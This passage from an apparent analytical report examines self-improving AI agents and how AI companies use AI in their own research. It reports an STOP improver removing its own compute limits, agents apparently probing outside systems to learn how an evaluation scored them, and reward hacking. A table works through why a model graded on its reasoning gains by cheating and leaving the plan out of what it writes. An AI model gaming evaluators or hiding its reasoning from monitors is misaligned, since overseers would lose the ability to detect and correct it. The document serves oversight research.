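The unrestricted rewrite raised the number of turns the agent could take from 12 to 28 and let the context build up over those turns. In the restricted version, the proposer also tried to raise the limit, to 18 turns, but the system rejected the edit because it used too many tokens and did worse on the validation tasks. The comparison is small, and the restricted search ran many more trials, but it shows a mild form of the delivery program's problem with the accounts department's processors. A score that counts only solved tasks does not penalise extra computing. In this case, the system already had permission to use the extra computing, so it did not draw on anything outside its limits.

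The remaining choice is where to keep the evaluator. Shah and Kathrotia keep it in read-only storage, partly because Wang and colleagues found edits that could affect scores in every system they audited.

### Early systems, 2023–2024

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early system that edits its own proposer. It starts with an *improver*, a short program that asks GPT-4 for several better versions of some other program and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored an improver I by how well it improves solutions to a set of ordinary tasks:

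û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over the tasks

Here u is the scoring function for a task, s is a first attempt at a solution and L is the language model. Each round applies the current improver to itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The main test task was to work out which bits in a string determine its label when some of the labels are wrong. Average performance on new instances rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The researchers also tried one improved improver on five other tasks without changing it further. On a logic problem of the kind that SAT solvers handle, it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original improver, but on an assignment problem the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

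While improving itself, the improver could read its own code and a description of the score, but not the tasks. GPT-4 could still use what it had learned in training. It proposed standard search methods that the researchers hadn't supplied, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early on to avoid getting stuck.

An early version of STOP also shows why it matters whether a self-improving system can edit the limits placed on it. Zelikman and colleagues wrote limits on computing into the improver's prompt, which the improver could edit, and later versions of the improver dropped them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, outside the code being revised.

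*Gödel Agent* (2024) describes an agent that rewrites its own logic to pursue high-level objectives. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it does this by monkey patching, which means changing a program's code while the program runs. The agent can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Gödel Agent* warns that a system's own edits may make it so complicated that it can no longer understand itself. This would be a practical version of the limits on self-knowledge that Demski and Garrabrant discuss, and it could stop an agent from improving long before it had changed everything it was allowed to change.

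### The instruction step in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) writes software and edits its own code. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it tests its rewrites instead of proving that they help. The system keeps an archive of earlier agents, picks some as parents, and has each parent produce a modified copy of itself. It keeps working copies even when they aren't the best so far, because a mediocre agent may lead to a better one.

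The parent does not choose its own modification, however. A separate step written by the researchers first examines what the agent did and writes an instruction, and the agent then carries it out. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, reprint the prompt for this step. It gives a language model the following material:

- the agent's code
- the log of its attempt to fix a reported bug
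- the bug report and the agent's proposed fix
- the private tests for that bug, with their results.

The model must choose one improvement to the agent's general ability and write it up as if reporting an issue to a software engineer. It can read the private tests, which the agent never saw during the task. Only the prompt's instruction not to propose anything specific to one bug keeps information from those tests out of the edit.

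No agent in the archive can edit this step. The agents can still get better at improving themselves, because carrying out an instruction and passing the test are both coding tasks, so an agent that programs better also makes better edits to its own software. Zhang and colleagues point out that this overlap is specific to coding. If the task were writing poems, an agent could become a better poet without getting any better at editing its software.

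### Making the improvement step editable

*Hyperagents* removes the fixed instruction step. A *hyperagent* is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can edit itself. At the start, the meta agent receives little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code, the location of earlier evaluation results, and the number of rounds left. It has one tool for running commands and one for editing files. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of agents and grows it by branching from earlier ones.

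In coding, this made little difference. Over 80 rounds, Hyperagents raised the share of training tasks solved from 14% to 34%, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine had raised it from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark, Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine from 14.2% to 30.7%. Hyperagents gained about as much even though the researchers hadn't designed it specifically for coding.

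The next two tasks were outside coding. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, which a simulator uses to train a four-legged robot. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs on the final tests.

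| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original instruction step | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instruction step rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the initial meta agent making every edit | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The last two rows are ablations, in which the researchers removed one feature to see how much it contributed. In one, the initial meta agent made every edit, so the system could improve the task agent but not the way it made improvements. In the other, there was no archive, so each new agent replaced the one before. Both versions did significantly worse than the full system on both tasks.

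In the robot task, a reward for height alone teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Jumping scores better, but it requires crouching first, which this reward discourages. Hyperagents almost always produced rewards that led to jumping, while the version with hand-written instructions often produced rewards that led only to standing.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the initial agent scored zero in paper review because it didn't put its answers in the required format. An agent that fixed the format and then guessed would be right about half the time, so the rise from 0 to 0.710 overstates the improvement in reviewing. A comparison with the version whose instructions people rewrote by hand is more informative, and that difference was not statistically significant on either task. The editable step did about as well as human customisation, and perhaps somewhat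 better.

### Whether the ability to improve carries over

The researchers also tested whether the meta agents had learned anything general about improving agents. They took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. To separate the meta agent's progress from the task agents', they froze the meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds. They then measured how much better the best new task agent performed than the starting one.

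| Parts moved to the new task | Median gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in a similar test. This is the clearest evidence in *Hyperagents* that a system can improve its proposer in a way that carries over to new tasks.

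Even so, the starting agent again scored zero because of its output format, so some of the gain may come from a meta agent that had already learned to fix formats, a useful but narrow skill. A longer experiment also suggests that the gain from transfer is modest. After 200 rounds in which the whole system could keep changing, the version that started afresh had nearly caught up with the version that used transferred hyperagents. They scored 0.610 and 0.640, and the difference was not significant.

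In another run, the researchers used a transferred meta agent to improve a strong grading program written by people. The grader's accuracy on the full set of solutions rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mostly because it got better at recognising partly correct answers, though it became slightly worse on fully correct ones. Zhang and colleagues say that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds in their settings, and that their results don't establish improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit.

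The paper attributes the transfer to features the hyperagents added to themselves, chiefly performance records and a lasting memory. One hyperagent wrote code to log each generation's score and check whether recent scores were rising. Other code stored notes for later rounds. In one case, the notes recorded that one version of the paper-reviewing agent was too harsh, and that a later correction had gone too far, leaving an agent that accepted 94% of papers. The next edit made the agent stricter again.

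These features fit the pattern suggested by the worked example, in which a self-improving search tends to keep changes that give its proposer more useful information. The meta agent could open the files of earlier results from the beginning, so the new code made them easier to use but did not widen its permissions. The transfer test does not show how much the memory contributed by itself, because the researchers moved the meta agent as a whole.

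### What stays fixed

An appendix to *Hyperagents* lists the parts the system can edit, including its prompts, tools, memory, error handling, and the number and arrangement of its calls to the language model. The model itself, the evaluator, the tasks and the number of rounds stay fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents is also fixed. The researchers kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to make runs comparable.

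| System | What the proposer reads | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Its own code and a description of the score, but not the tasks | The improver | Language model, tasks and scoring function |
| Gödel Agent | Its own running code and its objectives | Its own logic, including how it modifies itself | Language model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, plus logs, tests and results in the instruction step | The coding agent | Language model, instruction step, evaluation, archive and choice of parents |
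| Hyperagents | The archive of earlier agents and their results | The task agent and the meta agent | Language model, evaluator, tasks, number of rounds and, usually, choice of parents |
| Self-Harness | Summaries of failures, successes and earlier edits | Certain settings in one harness file | Language model, evaluator, tasks and acceptance rule |

The number of rounds only loosely limits how much computing the agents use. Zhang and colleagues count each opportunity to produce a new agent as a round, and within a round an agent may call the language model any number of times until it reaches a time limit. Making ten calls where its parent made one does not lower an agent's score, although the agent can use only the computing that the designers have provided. The agents' code runs in an isolated container without general access to outside networks.

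In a further experiment, the researchers also made the rule for choosing parents editable. The system began by picking parents at random, and the newest agent could rewrite that rule. The researchers averaged the scores on the two tasks.

| Rule for choosing parents | Median score |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 |
| Fixed rule written by the researchers | 0.532 |

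These differences were not significant either. Within the first few rounds of every run, the agents replaced random choice with a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard method that gives a bonus to options that have had fewer tries. Later versions added further bonuses, and some explored more when progress slowed. The added complexity seems to have made the rules they wrote fragile, and these never beat the simple hand-written one. Better rules would have given the agents more control over the direction of the search, but still no control over the scores.

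Freezing the model's weights is common but not necessary. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that changes its model's weights along with its harness, and also studies repairs to the part of the harness that handles evaluation. Still, no system described here rewrites every part of itself. Zhang and colleagues observe that every working system keeps something fixed, such as its hardware or its objective. They suggest that later work let systems change more of these fixed parts, starting with the choice of parents and the evaluation, then the environment in which the system runs, and eventually the hardware. Each step would remove something that now keeps the search's effects inside its formal problem.

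### More to read, better edits

Meta-Harness measures the value of read access. Its proposer is Claude Code, a coding agent, running the model Opus 4.6. The proposer can read a folder containing the code, scores and full run records of every harness tried so far. A run record contains the prompts, tool calls, model outputs and changes in the harness's memory. One evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens of these records, far too much for the model to read at once, so the proposer searches the folder as a programmer would. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files before each proposal.

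Lee and colleagues tested which information mattered on a task where a model sorts texts into categories after seeing labelled examples. They gave three proposers different information and compared the accuracy of the harnesses each wrote.

| What the proposer could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries of the runs | 34.9% | 38.7% |
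| Code, scores and full run records | 50.0% | 56.7% |

All three proposers could read past code, so the large gain comes from the run records. Lee and colleagues argue that a summary often omits the detail needed to trace a failure to its cause, because a harness's decision about what to store may cause a failure only many steps later. In their longer experiments, the proposer used the records to work out which of several simultaneous changes had made performance worse, and then tried safer ones.

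The company running the delivery program would notice a difference of 15 percentage points, so performance pressure seems to favour wider read access, which fits Gwern's argument about tools and agents. But this is one comparison on one kind of task, and the proposer with full records also had far more text to work through. Self-Harness made substantial gains with structured summaries of failures, so full records can't be essential everywhere. Because the two systems used different tasks and starting harnesses, these results don't show how much Self-Harness would have gained from raw records.

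Run records mostly concern the agent's own behaviour, but they can also describe its surroundings. In one Self-Harness run, the records showed that the agent wasted much of its time on slow external downloads, and the edited harness switched to a different approach after a download timed out. A proposer that reads such records gets information about the network along with the reasons the agent failed. The designer could prevent this only by removing the details that explain the failure.

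Lee and colleagues withheld only the results on the final test set from their proposer, because seeing them would have made the test worthless. Developers thus already restrict what a proposer can read when they have a clear reason to. This restriction didn't deprive the search of anything its designers wanted it to have. Restricting access to run records would be harder to defend in a company that judges its engineers by the benchmark.

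### What the proposer knows and what the selection rule knows

The reply to Skalse's critic was that an optimiser inside a capable system may or may not have access to the system's world model. In these agents, the two halves of the optimiser differ in this respect. The proposer is a language model, which also stores most of the system's knowledge of the world. It has learned about search algorithms, operating systems, networks and much else before it makes its first edit, so it doesn't need to study its hardware to learn about them. The proposer and the world model are the same network, so no self-improvement is needed to connect them.

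The selection rule, by contrast, can be a line of arithmetic. In the main Hyperagents experiments, an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores, and n is the number of its working children. An agent whose score equals m and which has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 0.2 lower but has no children gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. The rule uses two facts about each agent, and neither says how the agent earned its score. If an agent scored well because of something in its surroundings, the rule would favour it just as it favours one that reasons better.

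These systems therefore partly resemble the worked example's timed design with an informed proposer. A language model's general knowledge may include how networks operate but not which machines are in the next room. The sandbox keeps an edit from reaching those machines even if the proposer suggests it. Most of the tests also reward correct answers, and another processor would often do little to improve those.

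Replacing the language model with a less informed proposer would make improvements harder to find. The methods that GPT-4 wrote into STOP, and the rule that every Hyperagents run rediscovered within a few rounds, were already in textbooks. A proposer without that background would have to find them by trial and error. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the improver got worse with each attempt to improve itself, though GPT-3.5 was weaker in general and not only less knowledgeable.

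## What AI companies report about AI used to build AI

The research prototypes mostly rewrote the software around their language models and left the models' weights unchanged. A company that trains its next model changes the weights too, and its current models write much of the code involved. "The optimiser" at such a company could therefore mean the algorithm that adjusts the weights, the network whose weights it adjusts, the AI agents that write training code and run experiments, or the people who approve changes.

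### Four optimisers in one training pipeline

| Optimiser | What it can read | What it can change | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Every weight, and the error or reward on each example | The weights | Much of the data, and how graders compute rewards |
| The network in training | Its task, and whatever its tools return | Files in its sandbox, and its own weights indirectly, through what earns reward | What its tasks and training documents reveal about the company's systems |
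| AI agents that do research | Code, logs and running jobs | Code, settings and experiments, subject to review | Which graders, tests and monitors they can edit |
| People who approve changes | Reports, results and as much code as they have time for | Goals, permissions and whether a run continues | How often they refuse a change, and why |

Gradient descent has complete access to the weights but treats them only as numbers in a formula. Some weights may store facts about the company's computers, but gradient descent can't look those facts up to plan a change. If the network uses such a fact to score better, gradient descent still strengthens the weights responsible. Similarly, the evolution strategy in the car racer found good uses for a network without reading that network.

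The network being trained contains the world model. During reinforcement learning it attempts tasks with tools, and a grader scores each attempt. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most capable models without live internet access, in sandboxes that restrict their privileges, on virtual machines inside a closed computer network. OpenAI tightened these limits after an incident in July 2026. METR, which tests AI models, reported in August that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had acted on outside systems, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI now has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes, and it also monitors its models because it no longer trusts sandboxing alone. Like the sealed bunker that Byrnes imagined, these measures restrict a network's actions without limiting its knowledge.

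Agents that do research need wider access, because they work on the company's real systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an example in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time and found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Claude could not have done it without being able to read the state of live training jobs.

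Some agents also work on the evaluator. In September 2026 OpenAI issued guidelines for training its most capable models. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the guidelines call for agents to find and repair flawed training environments, so that a model can't earn reward by exploiting the flaws. An environment includes the task and usually its scoring, so these agents can edit another optimiser's evaluator. This is safer than letting an optimiser edit its own evaluator, provided that the repairing agent gains nothing from the reward of the model being trained. But the agent and that model may be versions of the same model, with the same blind spots.

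A model can also influence its successor by generating practice data or grading answers, without changing any training code. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI wants its teams to be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model, so that they can undo the effects.

People have the widest authority but limited time to read. Under the guidelines, a team must write a safety case before it starts or continues a major reinforcement learning run. Bu reports that another staff member then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent, and that several senior leaders review the case, each with a veto. For ordinary code, Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged into the codebase. From a retrospective analysis, Anthropic estimates that this reviewer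 would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The estimate doesn't show how often a Claude reviewer misses the kinds of mistakes Claude makes when writing code.

### Searches that speed up training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, is a clear example of a language model improving the process that trains it. People supply a program and mark the parts that may change. Google's Gemini language models propose edits to those parts, and automatic tests run and score each new version. The system stores the best versions in a database and draws on them for later proposals.

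In one task, AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit Google's chips. Its rule made the operation 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. The evaluator measured running time on real chips, but the rest of the system used only the block sizes that each rule returned. This left little room for anything like program 3 in the worked example, unless the rule's code could do something else while it ran. In another task, assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, the evaluator was a simulator built from records of past workloads. The same proposer can therefore work with either a measured or a calculated score, and engineers choose which to use for each task.

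Anthropic runs a similar search to test each new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was and is not a speed-up of real training. The company fixes the goal and the checks in advance, but it doesn't say whether a speed-up would count if the program got it by using more hardware than the test assigns.

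In a longer experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the agents did not control how their work was evaluated. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

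### What the companies' figures count

The best-known figure is that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative, partly because other software generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders' higher estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code.

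In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many of them the agents could replace. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that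 would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

Both companies use AI to judge some of these results. A Claude model decides whether a Claude coding session succeeded, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate its agents' success rates. Staff surveys have problems too. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks that estimate is too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, was more cautious about overall speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports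 that the company considers its research significantly faster with AI but doesn't yet believe it is twice as fast. Both estimates can be roughly right, because a researcher who produces more code may still have to wait for computing time or a colleague's decision.

Even perfectly accurate figures, such as the share of code written by AI, would not show what the AI can access. An agent could write 80% of a company's code while seeing one file at a time, or while reading every log on the cluster. The company could raise that share to 95% without changing the agents' permissions. Giving the agents write access to the graders would matter far more, even if the share stayed at 80%.

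The figures are more useful as evidence of how long people will keep choosing the goals. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and prompted its models to suggest what to do next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The 64% is weak evidence about who has better judgement overall, because the first set included only moments when the researcher had already gone wrong.

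### A rule about what graders can read

One of OpenAI's September guidelines concerns access between parts. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. The guidelines come from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which describes full safety cases as something the company is working towards.

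Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Let c be this written reasoning, and let a be the answer and any actions the model took with its tools. If a grader reads both, the reward is R(c, a), and training favours whatever raises its average. Under the rule, the reward is R(a), so two attempts with the same answer and actions earn the same reward even if their written reasoning differs.

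Suppose a flaw in a programming task lets a model pass the tests by cheating. Honest work passes half the time, cheating always passes, and each pass earns 1 point. The grader can't detect cheating from the finished program, but if it can read the model's reasoning, it subtracts 1 point whenever it finds a plan to cheat.

| What the model does | Average reward if the grader reads the reasoning | Average reward if it does not |
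|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 0 | 1 |
| Cheats and leaves the plan out | 1 | 1 |

If the grader reads the model's reasoning, the model earns the most reward by cheating and leaving the plan out of its reasoning. A rule against grading the reasoning doesn't make the model honest, because cheating still earns reward, but it removes the incentive to leave the plan out. A separate monitor, whose verdicts don't affect the reward, can then find the plan and alert engineers, who can repair the tests. OpenAI's post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* gives the same reason for the rule: a model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to write misleading reasoning.

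Here, giving the evaluator less information makes the system safer. Hibbard's remedy for the agent with pictures on its camera lens gave the evaluator more information, by calculating reward from the agent's beliefs. The cases differ because written reasoning is an output, which a model can change without changing what it believes or does. Rewarding clean reasoning may therefore change only what the model writes.

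People can restore the link when they choose which models to keep. If a company discards every model whose reasoning the monitor flags, it selects partly for what models write in their reasoning, even though no grader reads it. The firm selected in the same way when it kept the most accurate of its ten predictors.

The rule also doesn't stop training from changing how the model reasons. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a high reward makes every token of an attempt more likely, including the tokens of the reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Models that predict text better also tend to solve more problems without writing out any working, and a monitor can't find a plan that the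 model didn't write down. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

A rule against giving graders the model's reasoning does not guarantee that they never receive it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders did receive the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. A diagram based on OpenAI's policy would have omitted this path from the reasoning to the reward. The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model by staff or customers.

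### What a company would have to publish

Public evidence about AI that does AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI* by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. To answer this report's question for a particular company, outsiders would first need to know which code, logs and model weights each kind of agent can read, and whether any agent can edit graders, tests, monitoring software or its own permissions. They would need this information for all the company's models, because restricting one moves work to others. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model on August 7, the number of processors assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the decline.

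Outsiders would also need to know how the company scores proposed changes. For a search that speeds up training code, this includes whether the evaluator measures time or calculates it, and whether it counts all the hardware a candidate uses. When an agent proposes a new scoring rule, a person or a system must judge the proposal, and the worked example shows that the outcome depends heavily on the standard used.

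A map describes what the company intends, so the company would also have to run tests. Engineers could rerun the winning programs on a sealed machine and report which ones lost their advantage, or withhold the run records from an agent and measure how much worse its proposals become. They could also publish every known breach of an access rule, including accidental ones, and the number of runs they checked. Without that number, a company that checks carefully could appear worse than one that doesn't, because it would find more breaches to report.

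Companies have a fair reason not to publish everything, because a detailed description of their systems would help attackers, and future models might learn from it how their own training works. Outside assessors could avoid some of these risks by inspecting the systems privately and publishing their conclusions. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these assessors will receive model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data as each assessment requires.

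In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had earlier pledged. Under the terms he quotes for Apollo, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. One claim Apollo will examine is that training did not give models an incentive to work against their developers. To test it, Apollo will have to work out what the graders rewarded. As ITPro and Mowshowitz describe them, none of the four projects is meant to map which parts of the pipeline can read or change which others, although assessors with the source code could probably work out much of this.
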